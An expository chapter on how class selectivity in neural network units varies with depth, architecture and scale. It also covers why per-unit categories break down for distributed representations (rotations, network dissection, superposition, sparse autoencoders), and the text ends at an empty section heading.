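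## How the categories vary with depth, architecture and scale

Class selectivity varies across layers and networks even when training includes no reward or penalty for it. The best-supported pattern is a rise with depth. The effect of architecture is harder to establish because published comparisons change several things at once, and the main evidence on scale comes from transformers rather than convolutional networks.

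### Depth

Rafegas and colleagues calculated their class selectivity index for the filters in all five convolutional layers of VGG-M, using the 100 images that activated each filter most. They describe the shallow layers as having no class selectivity, although they found one second-layer filter that was highly selective for digital clocks. In the third layer, about 5% of filters were "quite class selective", and a few had an index close to 1. In the fifth layer, more than half had an index above 0.6, and 20% responded to fewer than 20 classes. The share of colour-selective filters fell from 40% in the first layer to about 20% in the deeper ones.

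They don't give the cut-off behind the 5%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. They don't report a chance level either, but it is easy to estimate. If a filter's top 100 images were drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes, they would cover about 95 classes, giving an index of about 0.05. More than half of the fifth-layer filters are therefore far above chance. An untrained network would provide a stricter baseline, because a random filter that happens to respond to green would respond more to classes such as frogs and cucumbers.

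A filter with an index of 0.6 is still far from a one-class filter, since about 40 classes appear among its top 100 images, an average of 2.5 images per class. The result is therefore compatible with Gale and colleagues' finding that in the fifth layer of AlexNet, the most common class supplied only about 10 of a filter's top 100 images.

All these counts come from one trained copy of VGG-M. Rafegas and colleagues mention similar results for two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S, and Morcos and colleagues, using a different index, also found that selectivity rose with depth. Selectivity probably rises partly because later filters have larger receptive fields and partly because they receive maps that earlier layers have already made somewhat selective.

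### Clusters in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0

In *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023) compared VGG-16 with EfficientNet-B0, a compact network with nine stages of layers, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used the single-filter method that Tzach and colleagues had applied to CIFAR-10. The method finds the classes whose outputs a filter raises and groups them into clusters.

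To summarize a layer, they compared its clusters with its noise, the above-threshold entries that fall outside any cluster. Write $s$ for the average number of classes per cluster, $k$ for the clusters per filter, $n$ for the noise entries per filter, $F$ for the number of filters and $L$ for the number of classes. Then

$$\text{signal}=\frac{s\,k\,F}{L},\qquad \text{noise}=\frac{n\,F}{L^2},\qquad \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}=\frac{s\,k\,L}{n}.$$

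The signal is the average number of filters that have a given class in one of their clusters. The noise is the average number of filters that wrongly link a given true class to a given other output. In layer 10 of VGG-16, the signal is 2.0 × 2.6 × 512/100 = 26.6 and the noise is 16.3 × 512/10,000 = 0.83, a ratio of 32. Classes that share a cluster also interfere with one another, but this adds only about 0.27 to the noise. The ratio would be about 1 if a filter's above-threshold entries were scattered at random.

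The last column of this table applies the formula to the published averages for CIFAR-100.

| Network and layer | Accuracy from this layer | Clusters per filter | Classes per cluster | Noise entries per filter | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, layer 2 | 35.2% | 5.8 | 3.2 | 988 | 1.9 |
| VGG-16, layer 4 | 43.9% | 5.1 | 2.8 | 552 | 2.6 |
| VGG-16, layer 7 | 57.7% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 118 | 6.4 |
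| VGG-16, layer 10 | 75.2% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 16 | 32 |
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 74.5% | 1.7 | 7.7 | 277 | 4.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, stage 1 | 25.9% | 2.9 | 5.3 | 1,208 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, stage 3 | 42.6% | 5.6 | 1.8 | 526 | 1.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, stage 5 | 50.3% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 309 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, stage 7 | 72.9% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 232 | 3.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, stage 9 | 86.7% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 32 | 11 |

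Meir and colleagues report a noise of about 29 for layer 4 of VGG-16, which would exceed the signal of 18, but their formula gives 7.1. They seem to have used 512 filters instead of the layer's 128.

The ratio rises with depth through most of both networks, which fits the trend that Rafegas and colleagues found. In the table, layer 13 of VGG-16 has a lower ratio than layer 7, but its accuracy is 17 points higher. EfficientNet-B0 is also more accurate than VGG-16, although its best ratio is about a third as high. These results give reason to doubt Meir and colleagues' claim that the falling noise is the underlying mechanism of successful deep learning. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio doesn't predict which of two architectures will be more accurate, and suggest that EfficientNet-B0 gains from a stronger signal.

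Which network has more specialized filters depends on the VGG-16 layer used for comparison. Clusters in EfficientNet-B0's last stage (stage 9) average 3.0 classes, compared with 2.0 in layer 10 of VGG-16 and 7.7 in layer 13. Layer 10 seems the better match for stage 9, even though layer 13 is the last convolutional layer, because VGG-16's accuracy stops rising at layer 10. Meir and colleagues attribute this plateau to the small images. By layer 10, a filter's field already covers the whole map, and the last three layers add little.

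The networks differed in more than architecture. VGG-16 was trained on 32×32-pixel images, whereas EfficientNet-B0 was pretrained on ImageNet and then given the same images enlarged to 224×224 pixels. Meir and colleagues averaged EfficientNet-B0's maps over patches before connecting them to the outputs, but used max pooling for VGG-16. Any of these differences could affect the clusters.

The number of classes also affects cluster size. Meir and colleagues trained both networks on subsets of CIFAR-100. Going from 10 labels to 100 increased the number of classes per cluster only from 1.6 to 2.0 in layer 10 of VGG-16, but from 2.2 to 7.7 in layer 13 and from 1.6 to 3.0 in the last stage of EfficientNet-B0. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, EfficientNet-B0 had 4.4 classes per cluster in its last stage. A typical last-stage filter had about 15 classes in its clusters on ImageNet, or 1.5% of the total,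 compared with 3.6% on CIFAR-100.

The ImageNet figures are rougher. The researchers lacked the computing resources to train the new output layers on all 1.4 million images, so they used 40,000 validation images for training and 10,000 for testing, which leaves only ten test images per class. They didn't run VGG-16 on ImageNet, so the comparison between architectures is based on CIFAR-100.

The clusters were useful for pruning. Each filter in layer 10 of VGG-16 had connections to all 100 outputs, and Meir and colleagues deleted those to classes outside the filter's clusters. This removed 95% of the 204,800 weights in the new output layer and left each class with connections from about 27 of the 512 filters. After about ten epochs of retraining, accuracy returned to roughly 75.2%. In EfficientNet-B0 they removed 96% of the output weights, and accuracy after retraining the whole network was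 87.3%, slightly above the original 86.7%. They note that retraining without pruning might have produced the same gain. These results show that the final decision can use few filters per class, but they do not show that the network can work without the other filters, because the procedure deletes only connections to the outputs.

### General kernels in deep layers

EfficientNet-B0 belongs to a family of networks that use depthwise separable convolutions, which split the work of an ordinary filter into two steps. First, each input map $X_j$ gets a single kernel $K_j$ of its own. Then a second set of weights, $W_{ij}$, mixes the resulting maps into output map $i$:

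$$Y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j),$$

where $*$ stands for sliding the kernel over the map. In an ordinary convolution, every pair of input and output maps has its own kernel. The split makes networks cheaper to run, and it also lets researchers study the kernels' spatial patterns separately from the mixing.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, looked for recurring shapes among millions of these depthwise kernels. They trained a network to compress each kernel to a single number and reconstruct it, then sorted the kernels by that number. Most fell into about ten patterns, such as a bright centre with a dark surround, an edge, or a cross. The patterns accounted for 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny and appeared in every layer, including the deepest. They were less common in some other architectures, and accounted for only 57% of the kernels in ConvMixer. Ordinary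 kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet showed no such structure on visual inspection.

In a follow-up, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, proposed that depthwise kernels converge on general sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they adapted a 2014 experiment by Jason Yosinski and colleagues:

1. Split ImageNet into man-made and natural classes.
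2. Train a ConvNeXt Tiny network on the man-made classes.
3. Copy its depthwise kernels, up to a chosen layer, into a new network and freeze them.
4. Train the rest of the new network on the natural classes.

In 2014, transferring whole filters lowered accuracy more as deeper layers were copied, which many researchers took as evidence that deep filters are specialized. Transferring depthwise kernels left accuracy unchanged at 86.9%, even when every layer used copied kernels. Shuffling the kernels across layers lowered it only to 86.2%, and repeating the kernels from the first three layers throughout the network didn't lower it at all.

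Kernels also transferred between less similar datasets. A small ConvNeXt network reached 52.4% accuracy on photographs of cat and dog breeds when it reused frozen kernels from its own earlier training on the same photographs. Using kernels from a network trained on food photographs raised its accuracy by 9.5 points. Transfers from a large dataset to a small one usually improved accuracy, while transfers from a small dataset to a large one usually reduced it. Training kernels on varied images therefore seems to help more than training them on images of the right subject.

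Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then reduced the set to eight kernels. They started with 50 reconstructed patterns, repeatedly dropped the one whose removal did the least damage, and refined the remaining patterns in a second search. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, trained on ImageNet with only these eight kernels, frozen except for a constant added to each copy, reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the same network with 6,624 trainable kernels. A HorNet network, which has a quite different structure, lost half a percentage point of accuracy with the same eight kernels.

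This is strong evidence that these networks need very little variety in the shapes of their depthwise kernels, but weaker evidence that they need these eight shapes in particular. When Babaiee and colleagues substituted eight random kernels in trained ConvNeXtV2 networks, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, but they didn't report training a network from scratch with random kernels held fixed, which would let the other weights adapt.

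### Why general kernels and selective responses can coexist

A kernel's shape alone doesn't show which classes a filter responds to, because the input maps and the mixing weights matter too. Suppose the maps of filters B (spaniels) and E (huskies) are inputs to a later layer, which applies the same blurring kernel to both. If the kernel's weights add up to 1, blurring leaves the average of each map unchanged (apart from effects at the borders), so the mixing weights determine the average response:

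| Weights for B and E | Spaniel | Husky | Either car | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | separates classes only |
| 1 and 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | both |
| 1 and −1 | 8 | −8 | 0 | separates members of a class only |

These responses are measured before any ReLU. One kernel shape produces filters in three of the four categories, so we can't tell how many of a network's filters are class-selective from the fact that it uses only eight shapes.

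Babaiee and colleagues found the recurring kernel shapes in EfficientNet networks, and Meir and colleagues found that the filters of one such network, EfficientNet-B0, link true classes to wrong outputs much less often in late stages than in early ones.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues claim that kernels have similar shapes and that their findings contradict the expected transition to class-specific filters in deeper layers. But they measured the accuracy of networks with transferred kernels, not the filters' responses to classes. A filter can be useful for a new task and still be selective on the old one. For example, a filter that responds only to sports cars among the man-made classes might be detecting glossy curves, and would then help to recognize beetles.

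Babaiee and colleagues also asked whether the mixing weights specialize instead. When they transferred and froze only those weights, accuracy on the food photographs fell from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the weights came from a network trained on the same photographs. Because the task hadn't changed, such a large loss suggests a problem with training around frozen weights. The researchers accept that the result doesn't establish whether the mixing weights are specialized.

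For ordinary filters, which combine kernel shape and mixing, they transferred all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 and kept 92.5% of the original accuracy. Smaller ResNets kept much less. They argue that if specialization were inherent to deep layers, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it, not less. However, ResNet-50 also has 2,048 filters in its last layer, four times as many as ResNet-18, so a new classifier has more responses to use. When they instead froze the late layers of ResNet-18 and retrained the early ones, the early layers appeared, by the same reasoning, to be the specialized ones. They present this as a challenge to the idea that deep layers are specialized, but it also suggests that transfer accuracy is an unreliable test of specialization, including in their own experiments.

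### Larger networks

Replacing every trained depthwise kernel in a finished network with the closest scaled and shifted copy of one of the eight universal shapes lowered accuracy by 7.2 points in ConvNeXtV2 Pico, but by only 3.5 points in ConvNeXtV2 Huge, which has almost 50,000 kernels. In the 2024 analysis by Babaiee and colleagues, the share of kernels that matched a recurring pattern fell from 97% in the Tiny version to 91% in Large and 82% in Huge, all trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. The smaller loss in Huge therefore probably doesn't mean that kernels in larger networks lie closer to the universal shapes. More likely, larger networks depend less on any one kernel.

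*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026) looks at responses instead. It tracks "Rosetta Neurons", which behave similarly in independently trained models. To find them, the researchers run the same inputs through two models, correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and keep the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. The language models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families and have up to 30 billion parameters. The vision models come from OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio and have up to 5 billion, and the researchers match them with image generators. All are transformers, and a "neuron" is one unit in the fully connected part of a transformer block, so the results don't directly concern convolutional filters.

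The number of shared neurons grew roughly as $N^{0.5}$ to $N^{0.7}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons. A model with ten times as many neurons would have about three to five times as many shared ones, so the proportion of shared neurons would be about a third to a half as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. DINOv3, a newer vision model, didn't follow the trend either, possibly because its training constrains the intermediate layers.

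For the vision models, GPT-5.4 judged each neuron from its top 20 images and their heatmaps, and counted it as monosemantic if a single visual feature explained all 20. In larger OpenCLIP models, more of the shared neurons were monosemantic and fewer of the others were. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern. For language models, the researchers used a measure based on how strongly a neuron's output weights favour a few words, and the difference between the two groups again grew with model size.

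Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features get a neuron almost to themselves, so they are easy to match between models, while the rest remain mixed together. If the importance of the feature with rank $r$ falls as $r^{-\beta}$, and the network divides its capacity to gain as much as possible, the isolation of that feature is

$$s_r=\max\!\left(\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1,\;0\right),\qquad r_0\propto N^{1/\beta}.$$

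With $\beta=2$, a network with four times as many neurons isolates twice as many features, and it isolates the smaller network's features more cleanly. The formula accounts for both the slow growth and the widening gap, although it assumes that training finds the best allocation.

Part of the gap is to be expected from the matching, since a neuron with one clear feature is easier to match than one with a mixture. The shared group might also become more select as it shrinks relative to the network. This can't explain the whole result, because a more select group would leave some fairly clear neurons in the remainder and raise its average, but the remainder became less monosemantic. A more serious concern is that the researchers drew the comparison neurons at random from the rest of the model without matching their layers. In some models the shared neurons are concentrated in early layers,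 where features tend to be simpler.

GPT-5.4 was a reasonable judge in a separate test. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, it was asked to pick which five of ten new images would activate the neuron. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But the other five images came from the bottom half of the neuron's responses, so the test didn't include the intermediate cases that are hardest to judge.

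Monosemanticity also differs from class selectivity. A neuron that responds to stripes is monosemantic, but it may respond equally to zebras, tigers and deckchairs. A neuron that responds to both storefronts and rows of produce might be highly selective for the class "grocery store", yet a judge could reasonably say it detects two unrelated things. The study therefore doesn't show whether larger networks have more class-selective neurons.

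### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparing the categories across networks requires using the same images, classes, pooling and score. Meir and colleagues' cluster sizes show how much the number of classes can matter, and Lado and Dobs found that pooling alone changed how many filters counted as face-selective. The choice of score can even reverse the result. Batch normalization, for example, lowered the class selectivity index but raised mutual information.

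The layers should also be at the same relative depth. One convention is to divide a layer's position by the total number of layers, which puts layer 10 of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers at about 0.77. But VGG-16's accuracy had stopped rising by then and EfficientNet-B0's had not, so comparing whole curves is safer than comparing one pair of layers. A comparison also needs a chance baseline, preferably from untrained copies of each network, and several trained copies to show how much of a difference is due to the random starting weights.

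| Condition | Rafegas and colleagues, layers of VGG-M | Meir and colleagues, two architectures on CIFAR-100 | *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | yes | same photographs at different sizes | no, each image generator made its own |
| Same classes | yes | yes | the score doesn't use classes |
| Same pooling | yes | no | yes |
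| Same score | yes | yes | yes |
| Matched relative depth | depth is what they compare | no | no |
| Chance baseline | no | not reported, but about 1 by the formula | untrained networks, for the number of matches only |
| Several trained copies | no | at least four | no, one per model size |

None of these comparisons meets every condition. The kernel studies aren't in the table because they don't measure responses to classes. Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet experiments come closer to meeting the conditions, since they train 20 copies at each setting and use the same images, pooling and score throughout. However, they compare different penalties and rewards within one architecture.

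None of the comparisons in the table measures within-class discrimination. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer came closest when they trained 192 ResNets on CIFAR-100's superclasses, varying depth and width among other settings, but they reported how well the subclass score predicted test accuracy, not how it changed with depth or width. Training several copies each of VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 on the 20 superclass labels and scoring them in the same way would allow a direct comparison of within-class discrimination between architectures.

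## Where categories fail to describe distributed representations

The four categories classify each filter separately, but a distributed representation encodes information in the combined activity of many filters. A filter's category may therefore depend on choices that have little to do with what the network has learned, such as which directions in activation space count as units, where the cut-offs are and which labels the images have.

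### Rotating two filters

Filter A responds to both breeds of dog, and filter C responds to spaniels and sedans. Their responses to an image are a pair of numbers, so each image is a point in a plane with one axis per filter. Turning the axes changes the numbers but leaves the points where they are. A turn of 45° gives two new units:

$$U=\frac{A+C}{\sqrt2},\qquad V=\frac{A-C}{\sqrt2}.$$

The table gives their mean responses, assuming that the noise in A and C is independent. Subclass variance is the part of the within-class variance that comes from differences between subclass means.

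| Unit | Spaniel | Husky | Sedan | Truck | Between-class variance | Subclass variance | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| U | 12.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| V | 0 | 5.7 | −5.7 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

A separates only classes and C separates only members of a class, but U and V each do both. The rotation loses no information, because (U+V)/√2 equals A and (U−V)/√2 equals C. A layer that takes weighted sums of A and C could get the same results from U and V with different weights. A unit at angle θ from A has a between-class variance of 16cos²θ and a subclass variance of 16sin²θ, so the total variance of 16 can be split in any proportion.

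The class selectivity index also changes. It is 0.80 for A and 0 for C, but 0.40 for U and undefined for V, because V's dog and car means (2.8 and −2.8) add up to zero.

### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions, which are weighted sums of many units, in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. For each unit and direction, they picked out the held-out images that produced the strongest response. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single unit. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of responses as a whole, and that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

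They judged this by eye, from a few rows of top images, which can mislead. Among the invented filters, U's strongest responses would all come from spaniels and V's from huskies, while A's would come from both breeds and C's from a mixture of spaniels and sedans. Someone who saw only the top images might conclude that the rotated units were purer. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a similar finding by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues from 2021, in which random directions had coherent top examples about as often as trained neurons did. Shi, Li and colleagues consider such patterns weak evidence about how a network represents anything.

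### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the objection with a score that uses the whole dataset. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues added the colour labels themselves, using a colour-naming scheme to give every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Their method scores each unit in four steps:

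1. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the values in the unit's feature maps exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the unit and the concept both cover by the area that at least one of them covers. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Count the unit as a detector for its best concept if the ratio is above 0.04.

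A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. The threshold for detection is low. If a unit's marked area and the concept are equally large, an overlap of 8% is enough.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if arbitrary directions matched concepts as well as individual units do. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation can't have removed any information, since the next layer could undo it exactly.

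The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the number of concepts matched by individual units fell in both. It also tested whether a network can learn from rotated responses. With the convolutional layers frozen, retraining the upper layers raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. So a rotation can remove most of the match between units and concepts with almost no loss of accuracy.

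The extended version also helps explain the 2013 result. For heads, the top images for one weighted sum looked highly consistent, but the sum's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

This is good evidence that AlexNet's units align better with human concepts than random directions do, but it doesn't show that they are the best directions available. A random rotation of 256 units spreads each unit thinly over all the new ones, which is a much larger change than mixing A with C. The experiment also counted concepts rather than classes or subclasses. The closest evidence on classes comes from the ablations by Zhou and colleagues, where removing a random direction damaged the worst-hit class less than removing a filter did.

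Training conditions can affect the alignment too. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet raised accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detected concepts. One explanation, suggested in the extended version, is that normalization makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training. This would fit the lower class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues found in networks with batch normalization, but neither group tested the explanation.

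### Why units might be special

In a network without ReLUs, nothing favours one set of axes over another. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) illustrates this with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. If a rotation $O$ turns the first layer's output, the second layer can turn it back:

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x.$$

A ReLU between the layers breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. V's mean response is −5.7 to sedans and 0 to spaniels, so the two would be hard to distinguish by V alone after a ReLU. Rotating the responses before the ReLU therefore changes what the next layer receives. Directions that a function such as the ReLU singles out are called a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a test for whether a trained network's responses cluster around them.

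Comparing networks is another way to test whether the axes are arbitrary. If they were, two networks trained from different starting weights might represent the same information, but their units would match only by chance. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared ResNet20 networks trained from different random starts, as well as networks with different architectures or training data. Their units matched better than chance, and better than they did after a rotation.

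*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks must have matching units if they are small enough for the task, the task is hard enough, and their adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation. These conditions are demanding, and the pruning results show that many image classifiers have far more filters than they need.

Units may be special only to a degree. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that, in essentially every comparison, the original axes of language models matched those of other models better than randomly rotated axes did, but worse than the best possible axes. Convolutional networks may differ, but the result agrees with the network dissection experiments. Sorting filters by their own responses is reasonable, but a low score doesn't show that the layer lacks the information, which is why Leavitt and Morcos had to search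 weighted sums of units.

### Three kinds of mixture

Even if units are special, many of them respond to more than one thing. Shi and colleagues separate three ideas that are easy to confuse:

- **Polysemanticity** means that a unit responds to several unrelated properties of the input.
- **Mixed selectivity**, a term from neuroscience, means that a unit responds to combinations of the variables in a task.
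- **Superposition** concerns the directions in which a layer stores its features. By the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition if their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. This makes it possible to store more features than there are units.

Polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. If A and C each carry one feature, U and V respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't overlap. A unit can also respond to varied images without being polysemantic. An output unit for "grocery store", for example, responds to different views of one class. By contrast, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* describes a unit in an earlier fully connected layer whose generated image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub.

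Mixed selectivity can be useful. Filter F, from the section on training, has a mean of 9 for spaniels and trucks and 1 for huskies and sedans. No weighted sum of A and C alone can separate spaniels and trucks from huskies and sedans. Adding F allows a weighted sum with a cut-off to split the four subclasses into any two groups. Shi and colleagues cite Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, who argued in 2013 that such mixtures help the brain classify combinations of conditions.

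Two filters can represent three features in superposition if the features' directions are 120° apart. Suppose the features stand for spaniels, huskies and sedans, and a picture contains only a spaniel, with strength $t$. Measuring the response along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strength for each feature. But if all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel, and the response is the same as for a picture that contains none of them. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

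When researchers look for subclass information, a linear classifier's failure to find a subclass doesn't prove that the layer has discarded it. Imagine a single unit that is positive for spaniels and negative for huskies, with each breed present independently in 5% of pictures. The best linear readout of this unit recovers only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are, but two ReLUs, one for each sign, can recover about 95%.

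Superposition may not be the only explanation for polysemantic filters. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic units also arise in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemanticity as one of the main reasons to study directions instead of neurons. But it also points out that scaling up a layer's responses can switch units in later layers on or off, so a direction may have different effects at different strengths.

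### Splitting a polysemantic channel

The usual scores can fail to detect polysemanticity. The class selectivity index, for example, barely falls when a channel responds to a second class out of 1,000. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

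Hesse and colleagues first look for channels that contribute strongly to the scores of two or more classes. Such a channel isn't necessarily polysemantic, since it might detect one thing that the classes share, such as fur in several breeds of dog. To check, they calculate how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the response for each class, then measure the cosine between the two classes' lists of contributions. If the same inputs drive the channel for both classes, the cosine is near 1. They call the channel polysemantic if the cosine is below 0.5. For clocks and cauliflowers, the cosine was 0.47.

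They then split the channel without changing the network's output. Write its incoming weights as $w=s+w_1+w_2$, where $w_1$ contains the weights that matter mainly for the first class, $w_2$ those for the second, and $s$ the rest. Three new channels take over, with weights $s+w_1$, $s+w_2$ and $s$. Adding the first two and subtracting the third restores the original:

$$(s+w_1)+(s+w_2)-s=w.$$

The table shows the average responses of the new channels as a percentage of the original channel's, for all the polysemantic channels found in the layer. The responses are to images that were not used to split the channels.

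| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Third new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

(The paper's text swaps the −9% and the −21%. The version in the table is more plausible, since each row should add up to about 100%.)

The split worked well for the classes it targeted, but the number of channels that count as polysemantic still depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.45, the clock and cauliflower channel would have counted as having a single meaning. Hesse and colleagues treat only two classes at a time, and expect that repeating the procedure would handle more.

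The result also makes the counts of class-specific filters harder to interpret. Before the split, one channel serves two classes, and afterwards two channels serve one class each, but the network gives the same answers. The counts therefore depend partly on how a network happens to divide its computation among channels.

### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of splitting channels one by one, researchers can look for a better set of units for the whole layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's responses $x$ from a larger set of features:

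$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which can't be negative. Training penalizes the total strength, so only a few features are active at once.

With standard settings, a sparse autoencoder's result doesn't depend on which axes the layer uses, so it should find equivalent features from A and C or from U and V, though these needn't be A and C themselves. If we ignore noise and subtract the truck means, huskies are 8 higher on A, sedans are 8 higher on C, and spaniels are 8 higher on both. Representing a spaniel takes a total strength of 16 with features A and C, but only 11.3 with a separate spaniel feature pointing halfway between the two axes. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one feature each for spaniels, huskies and sedans, none of which is a general dog detector. The autoencoder replaces an arbitrary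 choice of axes with a preference for sparse descriptions, which may or may not match how the network uses the information.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had units. Some features were clearer than any nearby unit. For example, a unit that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Earlier researchers had found units that detect curves at some angles but not others, and Gorton found features for several of the missing angles.

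Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. It separated mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the feature for both curves weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. The feature for both curves may have been a flaw in the first autoencoder, as she suspected, but the result also shows that how a unit separates depends on the penalty. Gorton presents these cases as examples rather than a systematic test.

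Two studies from June 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to the last stages of image classifiers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* expanded 768 channels into 8,192 features that explained 99.8% of the variance in the original responses. For three of eight selected features, all of the 50 strongest patches came from a single aircraft family: the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8. None of the eight was perfectly clean. For example, a landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and only 36% of the top patches for a wing-fairing feature came from its most common family.

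Blurring the image around a feature's strongest patch changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random area. The features therefore responded most strongly to important parts of the image, although the ablations had shown that the network didn't depend on any single feature.

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, studied a convolutional network that classifies images of neurons as healthy or as carrying one of three mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. Some of the network's channels responded to two cell structures, mitochondria and lysosomes, while the features of an autoencoder tended to isolate a single structure. Park and colleagues also report significantly more class-specific maps from the autoencoder than from the original network.

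These features were clearer, but the autoencoder chosen for interpretation left 72% of the variance in the network's responses unexplained. A linear classifier still reached 88.2% accuracy with features trained at that setting, compared with 90.3% for the original responses, so most of the class information survived. But finer distinctions within a class could have been lost with little effect on that accuracy. The autoencoder also had 3,866 active features, compared with 512 channels in the original layer, so it would be expected to contain more class-specific maps even if the proportion were the same.

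Clear features can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Sparse autoencoders are a useful source of candidate units, but each candidate therefore needs the same checks as a filter. Both sorting questions still apply, because any feature's responses vary both between and within classes.

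### Clusters or a continuum

Assigning units to categories is easiest if their scores form separate clusters, since any cut-off in the gap between them gives the same result. If the scores form a continuum, the number of units in each category depends on the cut-off.

An average, or a count at a single cut-off, can be the same whether filters form two distinct groups or vary continuously. Suppose a layer has 256 filters, and the class label explains none of the variance for half of them and all of it for the other half. In a second layer of the same size, the share explained is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Both layers have an average of 50% and 128 filters above a cut-off of 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 40% leaves the first count unchanged and raises the second by about 26. Many published results are averages or counts at a single cut-off.

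The figures that Rafegas and colleagues reported for the fifth layer of VGG-M look more like a continuum. More than half of its filters had an index above 0.6, but only 20% responded to fewer than 20 classes, which corresponds to an index above 0.81. At least 30% of the filters must therefore lie between 0.6 and 0.81. The layer can't consist only of filters that are either almost perfectly selective or barely selective, although its filters could still form clusters.

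Sorting units by hand runs into the same difficulty. In 2020, researchers sorted the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1 into families, including detectors for curves, boundaries, colour contrast and fur. They suspected that some families were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or said they had little confidence in them. In the deepest of the five layers, many units were too complex to describe as simple shapes but not yet specific to any object. The researchers had studied some units in great detail and others for only a few minutes, so more work might clarify some of the uncertain cases.

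Categories without natural borders can still be useful for comparisons. Bau and colleagues found that changing their IoU threshold changed the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. Similarly, it is safe to say that one layer has more class-selective filters than another if this holds at every reasonable cut-off. The exact number of such filters is much less meaningful because it depends on the cut-off chosen.

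### Changing the labels

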